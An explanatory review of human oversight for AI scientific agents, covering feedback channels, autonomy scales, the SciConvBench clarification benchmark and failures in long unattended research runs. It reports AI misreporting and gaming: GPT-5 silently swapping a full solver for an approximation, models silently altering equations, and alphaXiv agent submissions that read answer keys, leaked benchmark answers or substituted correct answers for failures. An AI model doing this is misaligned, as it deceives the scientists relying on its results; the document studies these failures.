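# Human-in-the-loop design for AI scientific agents: clarification, delegation and mixed-initiative control compared with full autonomy

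## What are AI scientific agents, and where can a person step in?

An AI scientific agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that plans and carries out steps of research. Depending on the system, it can use tools to search the literature, write and run code, query databases, start simulations or operate laboratory instruments. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes several such agents. Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, searched the literature and picked out a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it, and analysed the data. Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute, produced four papers with varying amounts of human input. Reviewers at an AI conference accepted three of the papers without knowing that an AI system had written them.

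Machines that choose experiments are older than language models. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, selected experiments that would distinguish between rival hypotheses, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Scientists instruct newer systems in ordinary sentences, which is convenient but causes many of their problems because ordinary sentences leave out details.

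*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of system, all of which companies and journalists tend to call "AI scientists". An assistant helps with particular activities under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and runs a multi-step computational workflow. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed domain. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them based on results. An AI scientific agent can be any of these except an assistant, provided a language model does the planning.

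*Defining AI Agents* (2026), following the OECD, defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. In fully autonomous operation, people set the goal and see the result but make no decisions in between. With a human in the loop, a person makes or approves some of the decisions during the run, though which ones and how many can vary widely.

### Planning, acting, observing

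*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, describes their basic parts. The language model controls the agent. It interprets the goal, breaks it into actions, calls tools, reads the results and revises the plan. The tools do what the model cannot do reliably by itself, such as estimating how a molecule fits into a protein or simulating how it moves. Memory holds intermediate results, earlier failures and instructions, so the agent can still use information from step 3 when it reaches step 60.

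Suppose a chemist wants a less toxic version of a known drug. The agent plans a few changes to the molecule, writes the altered molecule as a string of text, and sends the string to a program that predicts toxicity. It uses the resulting score to decide whether to keep the change, then tries another, until it judges the goal met or the budget runs out. No step requires a person, and the agent may use a toxicity program that the chemist would not have trusted. Li and colleagues warn that an error in a textual decision can lead to an invalid calculation, an expensive simulation or a physical experiment.

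### The decisions inside one study

*Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at two US national laboratories and two universities, retells a case that shows how many decisions even a short computational study involves. An expert worked with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, through the ordinary ChatGPT interface to study how thermonuclear burning starts in a hot spot of fusion fuel and spreads into the cold fuel around it. The expert wanted a reduced model, a simplified set of equations that keeps the main physics.

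GPT-5 turned the expert's concept into differential equations, added familiar physical ingredients, divided the problem into small steps that a computer can solve, and set up an optimization routine. The next stage was slow, because the simulation showed nothing physically interesting until the expert had manually tuned the state of the hot spot and the cold fuel, the conductivities, and the assumptions about how alpha particles (helium nuclei produced by fusion) lose their energy. The expert also had to recognise when the output was still noise. GPT-5 sometimes replaced a full numerical solution with a coarse approximation without reporting it, which the expert caught and rejected. The study ended with a compact formula that explained the simulated trends, and the expert valued that explanation more than any time saved.

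A scientist doing such a study alone would make at least these decisions:

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | What to ask, and what would count as an answer |
| Model | Which physics to keep and which to drop |
| Numerics | How finely to divide the problem, and whether an approximation may replace a full solution |
| Parameters | Fuel conditions, conductivities, how alpha particles slow down |
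| Experiments | Which quantities to vary, and when to stop |
| Reading the output | Whether a pattern is physics or noise |
| Explanation | Which theory accounts for the trends |
| Report | What to claim, and which failed runs to disclose |

An agent that runs from question to report makes all of them except the first, and may well make part of that one too. An underspecified task is a request that leaves out information the agent needs to do what the requester intends. A silent assumption is a choice the agent makes to fill that gap without telling the person. The swapped solver is an example, since few people think to write down in advance that a full solution must stay a full solution.

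### Four channels for feedback

Emami and colleagues reviewed existing systems and sorted them by the main channel through which human feedback enters the work.

The simplest channel is review of the finished artifact. A person poses the question, the agent handles everything from idea through experiments to manuscript, and the person judges the result. AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, works this way, and so does Kosmos, another FutureHouse agent. If the expert in the fusion study had reviewed only the finished work, the swapped solver would have been a few lines in the code behind the report. Emami and colleagues consider review at the end inadequate for catching fabrications and biases, and they want people to inspect code and logs during the work.

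Other systems put checkpoints between the phases of research. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a system of the same name with two modes. In autonomous mode, each subtask starts when the previous one ends. In co-pilot mode, the run stops after every subtask until a person has reviewed the work. The reviewer either lets the run proceed or sends the agent back to repeat the subtask with notes, for example that the literature review missed a particular paper. Denario, which also has checkpoints, gives the scientist finer control. It stores the inputs and outputs of each phase in plain text files, so the scientist can edit an intermediate result directly before the run resumes.

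A person can edit the plan before a phase of work begins, whereas a gate comes after the phase. With Organa, a robotic assistant for chemistry experiments, the scientist criticises the plan before the robot acts, and MAPPS prompts the user for approval at each step. In the fusion study, the expert could have ruled out coarse approximations at this stage, provided the plan mentioned the solver.

Through the last channel, a person can interrupt at any time. FreePhDLabor lets a scientist interrupt a run and saves the correction in the agent's lasting memory, so that later steps take it into account. On ScienceClaw, scientists redirect agents by commenting on a shared platform. Emami and colleagues rate this channel as the highest level of human control, but they point out that either somebody has to watch the run continuously or the agent has to ask for help at the right times. In their small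 test on AstaBench, a benchmark of research tasks, the agent hardly asked at all unless told to ask before every action.

Artifact review is the most common of the four channels, accounting for seven of the 19 representative systems in the paper's table, while each of the others accounts for four. The systems were chosen as examples, so these proportions shouldn't be given much weight. A firmer finding, from the paper's broader reading of the literature, is that most recent work confines people to setting goals and checking results. In all seven artifact-review systems, people give a single overall verdict after the work is over.

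### Why one autonomy level is a poor description

A single level of autonomy doesn't describe an agent well, most clearly when the system offers more than one setting. Several groups have nevertheless rated agents this way, as engineers do with self-driving cars, placing one agent at level 2, for example, and another at level 4.

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, a system for design problems such as finding new antibiotics. SAGA is based on the premise that scientists rarely know the right scoring rule in advance. Optimizing only for predicted antibacterial activity, for example, produces molecules that score well but make poor drugs. SAGA therefore revises its objectives as it runs, using four modules. A planner proposes objectives, an implementer turns each one into a scoring program, an optimizer searches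 for candidates that score well, and an analyzer examines the results and sends its findings to the planner.

The three modes differ in how much the scientist is involved. In co-pilot mode, the scientist accepts or revises both the planner's objectives and the analyzer's report in every round, so a chemist who notices too many unusual rings in the candidate molecules can add a constraint early. In semi-pilot mode, the scientist responds only to the analyzer. In autopilot mode, the modules do everything, and the analyzer can end the run by itself.

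For physical experiments, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, propose dropping the single level in favour of a profile made of four questions. Who chooses the scientific objective? Who chooses the next experiment or measurement? Who handles execution and recovery from failures? Who determines whether the evidence supports the claim? SAGA's search is computational, but the questions carry over well enough:

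| | Co-pilot | Semi-pilot | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Scientist sets the goal and approves each scoring objective | Scientist sets the goal; planner sets scoring objectives after the scientist's feedback | Scientist sets the goal; planner sets scoring objectives |
| Next candidate | Optimizer | Optimizer | Optimizer |
| Execution | Implementer and optimizer | Implementer and optimizer | Implementer and optimizer |
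| Judging results during the run | Scientist, using the analyzer's report | Scientist, using the analyzer's report | Analyzer |

Two of the four rows are the same in every mode. Even in the mode with the most human control, the scientist has no say over the implementer's code, so they would notice a bad program for "easy to synthesize" only through its effects on the results. The mode names also leave out later work, when Du and colleagues had 28 of the designed molecules synthesized and tested on bacteria. Xu and colleagues want a profile to include human work before and after a run because a system that operates unattended for hours can still depend on a great deal of human labour.

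Li and colleagues rank molecular agents on a four-level scale, by the widest feedback loop an agent can reliably close without a mandatory human decision inside it. At L1, the agent makes recommendations or follows a fixed workflow. At L2, it closes the computational loop, so computed evidence changes what it does next, such as which molecule it tries or when it stops. At L3, it closes the physical loop by designing and running a physical experiment and using the outcome. At L4, it would also set its own research agenda, but they found no system that does. An agent gets credit for a wider loop only if it also closes the narrower ones. Coscientist, which plans and executes chemistry experiments, is at L3. AutoLabs corrects its own laboratory procedures but needs a person to verify them before the instruments start, so it is at L2.

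Under these rules, monitoring a run, inspecting it afterwards and pressing an emergency stop do not count as mandatory decisions. An agent that a scientist can redirect at any moment may therefore be at the same level as one that nobody checks until the end. SAGA's three modes are arguably all L2, since in each the optimizer revises candidates from computed scores without anyone approving the revisions. Li and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of consequential decisions at which the run must wait for a person. This helps, but a run with 40 such decisions and four mandatory stops scores 0.1 whether the stops concern the hypothesis or a minor detail such as file names.

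The same label can mean different things on different scales. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model with the help of agents, uses a five-level scale on which L3 means that consequential decisions require human approval. For Li and colleagues, L3 means that the ordinary workflow has no mandatory approval. *ZGCM-1* also gives a good reason to distrust any overall level. Nine of the model's developers rated the agents' autonomy on 11 kinds of task, and the result was L4 for running experiments but L2 for designing the model's architecture. An average of L3 would describe neither task, although the exact levels are imprecise because they are the developers' opinions of their own workflow.

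We can also infer little about how good an agent is from its level of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer can require a very capable agent to get a user's approval, or let a poor one run while the user only observes. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, also distinguish doing the work from having the authority to decide. For example, a "critic" agent may find a fatal flaw but have no power to stop the run. A useful description of a system therefore lists the decisions and who has the authority to make each one.

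### Four ways to share the decisions

Clarification lets the person decide what the request means. When the agent detects missing or contradictory information, it sends a clarification request, a question about the task. In the fusion study, it could have asked whether a coarse approximation was acceptable. The person gets to decide such a point only if the agent asks about it.

In delegation, the person gives the agent a task and states in advance what it may decide, the limits on that authority and the conditions under which it must hand the task back. For example, the fusion expert could have let GPT-5 choose the step size freely but required it to come back before changing any physics.

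Under mixed-initiative control, either the person or the agent can start, change, pause or take over work, so the expert could have taken over the parameter tuning halfway through and handed it back later. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when researchers in human-computer interaction were debating whether software should act by itself or wait for commands. Eric Horvitz's 1999 conference paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which Emami and colleagues cite, treated acting, asking and doing nothing as options with expected benefits and drawbacks.

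In shared scheduling, the person and the agents decide together which tasks each will do, when, and in what order the person answers questions. The main concern is how the scientist's time is used. This barely matters with one agent and one short study. But if five agents run overnight, and by morning two are waiting for an answer and one is about to use up the last of a sample, the scientist has to decide which agent to respond to first.

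## Why does an agent that never asks start on the wrong task?

A scientist's request is often only a sentence or two long, and several studies can fit the same words. An agent that never asks has to choose one, and it usually chooses a plausible one and carries it out competently. The code runs, the plots look normal and the report reaches a conclusion, so the scientist may not notice that the work answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

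### One request, two studies

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to simulate the flow past a cylinder and report the forces on it. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, use flow over a cylinder to illustrate what can happen when an agent skips clarification. The request leaves out the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity:

Re = UD/ν

Here U is the speed of the incoming fluid, D is the cylinder's diameter, and ν is the kinematic viscosity, a measure of how strongly the fluid resists flowing. At a low Reynolds number, the flow behind the cylinder becomes steady. Above about 40 or 45, according to INGV's *Fixed cylinder Re 100*, vortices break away from the cylinder at regular intervals, and the forces on it oscillate. At much higher values, the flow can become chaotic.

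Two standard test problems lie on either side of that change: TU Dortmund's *DFG flow around cylinder benchmark 2D-1, laminar case (Re=20)* and *DFG flow around cylinder benchmark 2D-2, time-periodic case (Re=100)*. The cylinder is 0.1 m across and the kinematic viscosity is 0.001 m²/s, so a mean inflow speed of 0.2 m/s gives Re = 20 and a speed of 1 m/s gives Re = 100. The engineer's request fits both:

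| Part of the specification | Study at Re = 20 | Study at Re = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find the steady force | Find how the force oscillates |
| Geometry | 0.1 m cylinder in a channel | The same |
| Governing physics | Steady flow equations | Time-dependent flow equations |
| Material properties | Viscosity 0.001 m²/s | The same |
| Boundary conditions | Inflow at 0.2 m/s | Inflow at 1 m/s |
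| Initial conditions | None needed | A starting flow |
| Numerical controls | Mesh, convergence tolerance | Mesh, time step |
| Outputs | One drag and one lift coefficient | Drag and lift over time, vortex frequency |
| Tool settings | A steady solver | A time-dependent solver |

At Re = 20, the reference drag coefficient (the drag force scaled by the fluid's density and speed and the cylinder's size) is steady at about 5.58. At Re = 100, the frequency at which the force oscillates may matter more than its average, because engineers need to avoid vibrations that make a structure resonate. An engineer worried about vibration who receives the Re = 20 study gets an accurate drag figure but no sign that the cylinder would shake. Checking the mesh or the code wouldn't reveal the problem, since the simulation is correct for the Reynolds number it used.

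Some developers instruct their agents to fill gaps in a request without asking. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) includes the system prompt of FoamHelper, an agent that runs fluid simulations in OpenFOAM. FoamHelper must ask the user where OpenFOAM is installed, but if the request is underspecified, it is supposed to assume sensible defaults, list them, and run the case to the end. The list is better than a silent assumption because the engineer can see, for example, the assumed inflow speed. But the prompt also forbids the agent to stop after setting up the case, so the engineer probably reads the list after the simulation has finished.

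### What researchers leave out

The cylinder request is invented, but researchers do write requests like it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, a deep research agent that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. The researchers reworded their request whenever an answer was unsatisfactory. This produced 203 pairs of first and last versions, and in 176 of them the last version contained information that the first lacked. In 45% of the 176, the missing information was about scope, such as the period or population. In 37% it was a precise technical term, and in 33% it was a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

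Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions in three existing benchmarks, gave both versions to three agents, and scored all the answers against the complete question. Removing all of this information at once lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores the most, while removing the preferences often made little difference.

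One question was about nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But an answer about methotrexate for eczema kept its full score when the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from the question, because the agent covered severe cases anyway.

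The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Citation checks are a common way to catch bad reports, but a report on the wrong patients would have passed them about as readily as one on the right patients. In 48% to 93% of runs on the vaguest questions, depending on the agent and benchmark, the agent gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

As the questions became vaguer, a larger share of the agents' search terms had not appeared in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on what the model learned in training. If so, the agent fills in missing details with whatever is most familiar to it, which is a reasonable guess for a typical user but a poor one for a scientist with an unusual problem.

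Training also helps explain why the agent guesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to developers training language models mainly to answer questions, not to determine when clarification is necessary. Telling the agent to ask may not fix this. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

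### A test with planted gaps

Somasekharan and colleagues built SciConvBench, released in May 2026, to measure whether a language model can turn a flawed request into the right scientific task. The model talks to a user and then writes a final specification, but doesn't have to run a simulation.

The benchmark covers fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. It defines a complete task as a specification with nine parts, which are the nine rows of the cylinder table above. People took sound problems from textbooks, existing benchmarks and software examples and edited each one by hand. They removed information that a responsible assistant should request in 570 cases and added statements that contradict each other in the other 572. Experts then reviewed each altered problem, which someone else had written, leaving 1,142 cases in total.

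A language model plays the scientist in these conversations. This simulated user sees the complete specification and answers only what the tested model asks. If the specification has no answer, the simulated user tells the tested model to make a reasonable assumption. The tested model has 11 turns and may ask one question per turn. No case has more than ten planted problems, so a model that asked about each would still have a turn left for the final specification.

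A judge, also a language model, makes three yes-or-no checks on each case:

- R = 1 if the final specification resolves every planted problem.
- I = 1 if it preserves the task the user intended.
- G = 1 if the model raised every planted problem with the user.

The final resolution rate is the share of cases with R = I = 1, whatever the value of G. The conversation-grounded resolution rate also requires G = 1. The silent resolution rate is the share with R = I = 1 but G = 0, where the specification is right but the user never heard about at least one of the choices in it. The final rate is therefore the sum of the other two.

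An agent that neither asks nor warns the user has a grounded rate of zero, so silent resolution is the best it can do.

### Why a correct guess counts against the agent

In one silent case, the request was to simulate an L-shaped structure with two clamped edges and a pull on its right side. The editors had removed a clear statement of which edges were clamped and the fact that no force acted on the inner edges of the L. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the user about gravity's direction and the mesh layout. It then wrote a specification with the correct clamped edges and force-free inner edges, without having discussed either with the user.

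An agent can also make a silent repair, which means correcting a contradiction in the request without mentioning it. Another request was for a steady heat calculation in a slab, but the equation it supplied describes temperature changing over time. The same model asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end, and the simulated user told it to make reasonable assumptions about all three. The model also dropped the time-dependent part of the equation without comment, although the user's permission covered only those three values. A user who had meant to study how the slab warms up would have received the wrong calculation.

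Somasekharan and colleagues count silent resolutions as a failure because nobody can audit a choice they don't know about, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Whether a silent choice is correct also depends partly on luck. Two engineers could send the same cylinder request, one needing Re = 20 and the other Re = 100. An agent that always assumes 20 would behave identically both times but be right only for the first engineer. A benchmark with one reference answer per request records only the lucky case as a success unless it also checks the conversation.

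This standard can be too strict. Few engineers want to be asked whether an edge with no stated load is force-free, since that is the usual convention. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An explicit warning during the conversation is less disruptive than a question, and the benchmark also counts it as raising the problem. A silent but correct specification is still more useful than a wrong one. For these reasons, it makes sense to look at the grounded and silent rates separately.

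### Results by model and domain

Each cell gives the conversation-grounded resolution rate in percent, first for missing information and then for contradictions:

| Model | Fluid mechanics | Solid mechanics | Materials science | Differential equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2 / 46.5 | 43.4 / 59.4 | 48.5 / 52.3 | 14.8 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9 / 65.2 | 27.6 / 91.8 | 52.3 / 61.5 | 63.9 / 86.3 |
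| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 / 45.8 | 20.2 / 78.2 | 46.2 / 52.3 | 57.4 / 71.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.5 / 51.0 | 38.2 / 72.4 | 66.2 / 47.1 | 72.1 / 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.5 / 17.4 | 23.7 / 25.3 | 47.7 / 21.8 | 57.4 / 63.0 |

All five models had instructions to look for missing details and contradictions and to ask about them, so these results overstate how well an agent without such instructions would do.

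Fluid mechanics is the hardest domain for missing information. The best model there, GPT-5.2, resolved 28.5% of cases through conversation and another 7.9% silently. In the remaining cases, nearly two thirds of the total, the specification was incomplete, wrong or no longer what the user had intended, so failure was far more common than lucky guessing.

The paper's best-known figure, 52.7%, needs a correction. The abstract presents it as the best result in fluid mechanics, but the discussion gives it as GPT-5.2's grounded rate on missing information overall, which fits the domain results much better. The paper also compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on SciConvBench and CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous everyday requests. The model resolved 86.1% of a filtered set of 115 CLAMBER cases but only 18.2% of the fluid mechanics cases with missing information. The detailed results give the fluid mechanics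 figure as 13.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, skill at clarifying everyday requests carries over poorly to fluid mechanics.

Across all domains, the models were worst at asking about numerical settings and solvers. They resolved only 6% to 19% of those gaps through conversation, compared with 24% to 54% of gaps in the governing physics. A default solver setting is easy to find and makes the simulation run, which may be why models rarely ask the user when the setting is missing. The swapped solver in the fusion study was this kind of choice.

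### Why contradictions are easier to handle

When a request contradicts itself, both conflicting parts are in the text. One user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to use Bernoulli's equation to find the water depth after a hydraulic jump, a sudden rise in the water level of a fast-flowing channel. The model pointed out that the equation assumes no energy loss, whereas a hydraulic jump loses a lot, and the user agreed to use the momentum equation instead. The words "Bernoulli" and "hydraulic jump" were enough to prompt the question. When a request omits something, no words in it signal the gap, so the model has to know what a complete specification would contain and compare the request with it.

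This is clearest in the numerical settings. The models resolved at most 19% of the problems through conversation when these settings were missing, but between 50% and 88% when they were contradictory.

Part of the advantage on contradictions comes from the benchmark's scoring, though. A case succeeds only if the model resolves every problem in it, and the paper's totals work out to about 3.7 missing items per case but only 1.2 contradictions. The advantage also varies a lot between models. With the four domains weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's grounded rate was 39% for missing information and 76% for contradictions. GPT-5.2's rates were 51% and 53%, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse on contradictions than on missing information.

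A model can also notice a conflict without mentioning it. Final resolution exceeded grounded resolution by an average of 8.2 percentage points for missing information and 14.7 for contradictions. Once a model recognises that two statements conflict, the repair is often obvious, and it can make the change without asking. On differential equations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced correct final specifications for 31.5% of the contradictory requests and didn't raise the conflict with the user in any of them.

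### How far the numbers can be trusted

The simulated user has a complete specification and answers every question consistently, whereas a real scientist may not have decided yet or may misremember. The choice of model for the simulated user seems to matter little. In an 80-case check with three different simulated users, Gemini 2.5 Pro's grounded rate stayed between 42.5% and 46.2%. But all three followed the same instructions, so the check provides little evidence about real people. Somasekharan and colleagues also have no results for human experts in the assistant's role, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

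Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the main results and was also one of the models tested. Across 80 cases, it agreed with a human expert 87.5% of the time on whether the specification was resolved, but only 71.2% of the time on the most important question, whether the conversation had covered the problems. There was only one expert, so some of the disagreement could be the expert's error. Small differences between models in the grounded rates shouldn't carry much weight.

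Gaps deliberately created in test problems may also differ from natural ones. Deleting a boundary condition from an undergraduate or early graduate problem creates a gap with one known answer. After a pilot, the team removed cases that every tested model solved well, which lowers the scores compared with an unfiltered set. The rates are therefore better evidence about which gaps are hard than about how often an agent would go wrong in a working laboratory.

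Newer models do better on at least part of the task. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations in October 2026 and took 40 of its 200 tasks from SciConvBench. In the cases with missing information, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 98.95% of the withheld facts, GPT-6 Astra (on a low reasoning setting) 88.86%, and the small GPT-5 nano 63.26%. The 23 configurations did not include any of the five models from the original test.

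These percentages are for individual facts, while a case counts toward the grounded rate only if the agent recovers every fact and ends with a correct specification. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of recovering each fact, it would recover all ten in a ten-gap case only about 60% of the time. The same model also played both the agent and the researcher in each configuration, so a high score may be partly due to a helpful partner. The improvement is probably real for the strongest models, but its size on the original measure is unknown.

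An agent can get all the facts and still end up with the wrong specification. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated researchers who were given four personalities. Among the missing-information conversations in which it failed the task, it had recovered every missing fact in 20% to 42%, depending on the personality.

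## What goes wrong later in an unattended research run?

A run can start with a clear goal and still go wrong. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two questions that people had already spent months answering. The questions came from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors wrote down the main question of each paper. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer them, with $3,000 for model calls, computing credits and open access to the web. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers.

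Reviewers rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents could handle the engineering: they read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. According to the team's essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but on the first day they tested these ideas on poor or synthetic data and dropped them. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that, and both stopped with more than half of the money unspent.

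Anyone who read the logs on the second morning could have seen that the agents had abandoned an ambitious idea on weak evidence, with five days left to test it properly. The agents also ignored instructions that needed no clarification. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit.

Two papers make a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and may have favoured their own approach.

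### An easier method in place of the planned one

Agents sometimes swap methods partway through, as GPT-5 did in the fusion study. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) lists "implementation drift under pressure" among six failures that recurred when a team tried to automate machine-learning research from idea to paper. The other five were bias towards training data, loss of earlier context, declarations of success despite obvious failure, weak knowledge of the field, and poor scientific taste. The team built six agents for the different stages, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the programming tool Claude Code, and gave them four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025. AI reviewed the papers at that conference, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by AI*,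 so acceptance there is weak evidence that an ordinary conference would have taken the paper.

More detailed cases come from a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks from August 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. The agents produced 936 studies. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. A team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv reported the results in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. It is uncertain how unattended the runs were, because the laboratories reported their own involvement and nobody fully verified it (Soha, *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*).

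In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, referees and editor. When the referees stopped work because their credits had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in every one:

- A program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the tested model the very functions it was meant to discover.
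- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. A person could have found any of these shortcuts by reading the code before the experiment ran.

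Sometimes an agent leaves out a step. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes a group of 2025 models that tried to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. They recruited 39 participants but left out the experimental condition, so the study had nothing to test. A quick review of the design before recruitment would have revealed the omission.

### Faults that look like findings

Research software often fails without stopping. Some of the 936 agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The raw output, available as soon as the calls came back, would have shown error messages instead of answers.

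*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A small language model scored zero on all three groups of programming problems an agent gave it, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model. An unverified project note said that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. The senior researcher told the agent to keep the small model and look for suitable tasks, and a later audit found that the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts an answer from the model's text. The same faulty program would have scored the larger model. The researcher could see the warning sign, zeros on every group, before the agent ran the larger model.

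Other faults produce results that look normal. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of life-science tasks, some with planted traps. In one task, the agent must find the parts of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software looks for narrow peaks by default, but this mark covers broad regions. The program returns a result that looks complete, but it has broken the regions into fragments and underestimated their total size. A biologist who knew the mark could have objected as soon as the agent accepted the default. This task belongs to a level of the benchmark that tests whether agents can analyse data and recognise when an analysis is unreliable. Eight models earned perfect scores in only 34.2% of the evaluations at that level.

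An agent can cause trouble even while its job is running normally. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had to change their agent's instructions because it kept checking the queue of a shared computing cluster. The log would have shown the repeated checks within hours of the first submission. Under the new instructions, the agent ended its turn after submitting a job, and an outside signal restarted it when the job had left the queue.

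### Small, safe variations

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent was the only researcher for about ten weeks on a project to design a vision transformer, a neural network that recognises images, under an unusual constraint that ruled out the standard recipes. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. People wrote the brief and stepped in at a few points, but the agent chose every experiment. It kept each change that beat the best design so far and undid the others.

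The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, from 69.67% to 96.59%. Its first hypothesis accounted for about four fifths of the gain, and by experiment 14 it had plateaued. Only six of the next 29 experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept proposing plausible changes to the settings and never concluded that it had run out of useful ones. A person keeping a running count of successes could have seen the plateau long before this phase ended at experiment 42.

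The team then gave the agent access to the literature. The share of experiments that changed the program's code, not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the increase to the wider range of actions open to the agent. But they also amended the brief at the same time to permit code changes, so the agent may have stuck to settings partly because it thought code changes were not allowed. It had changed code twice before the amendment, so it is hard to tell how it understood the rule. The recovery was modest in any case, with the share of successful experiments rising only from 36% to 38%.

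Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of the agent's caution on their own keep-or-undo rule, which would undo a bold idea after its first change even if the idea needed three changes to work. They attribute the rest to the agent itself, which went back to small changes whenever a bold idea failed and stuck to familiar papers. How much each cause contributed is a judgement, since this was one agent on one problem.

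The agent also carried settings from one dataset to the next without retesting them. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on the harder CIFAR-100. When the dataset changed, the agent started rechecking its settings only after a person prompted it.

The last phase used ImageNet-1K, a much larger dataset. The agent found an improvement of 0.26 points and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. Its notes repeatedly acknowledged that it was stuck. At one point it wrote "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation. A person supervising the run wouldn't have needed to diagnose the problem, because the agent had already described it in its notes.

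Larger groups of agents drift in the same way. According to the alphaXiv preprint, quoted in Times Higher Education, agents without human direction "clustered around small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants". Contact between agents can make this worse. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

### Contrary evidence and favourable results

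Something similar to the architecture agent's ignored note happened in the NeurIPS experiment. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get drafts reviewed by a second agent and several automated reviewing tools. Across ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Because the reviews were available during the run, a person could have read the second or third one and stopped the line of work.

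Huang and colleagues also found that agents noticed problems without acting on them. Their agents lost marks when they recognised a limitation in the data but left it out of their conclusions. A reader could catch this only by comparing the agent's working notes with its report, because the report alone would look confident and complete.

Favourable selection is harder to see, because an agent might run 20 versions of an experiment and report the best one, and the paper would look just like one about a single successful run. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that others need to reproduce a run. Without a trace, an outsider can't count the attempts the agent discarded, though the person running the agent could do so at any time.

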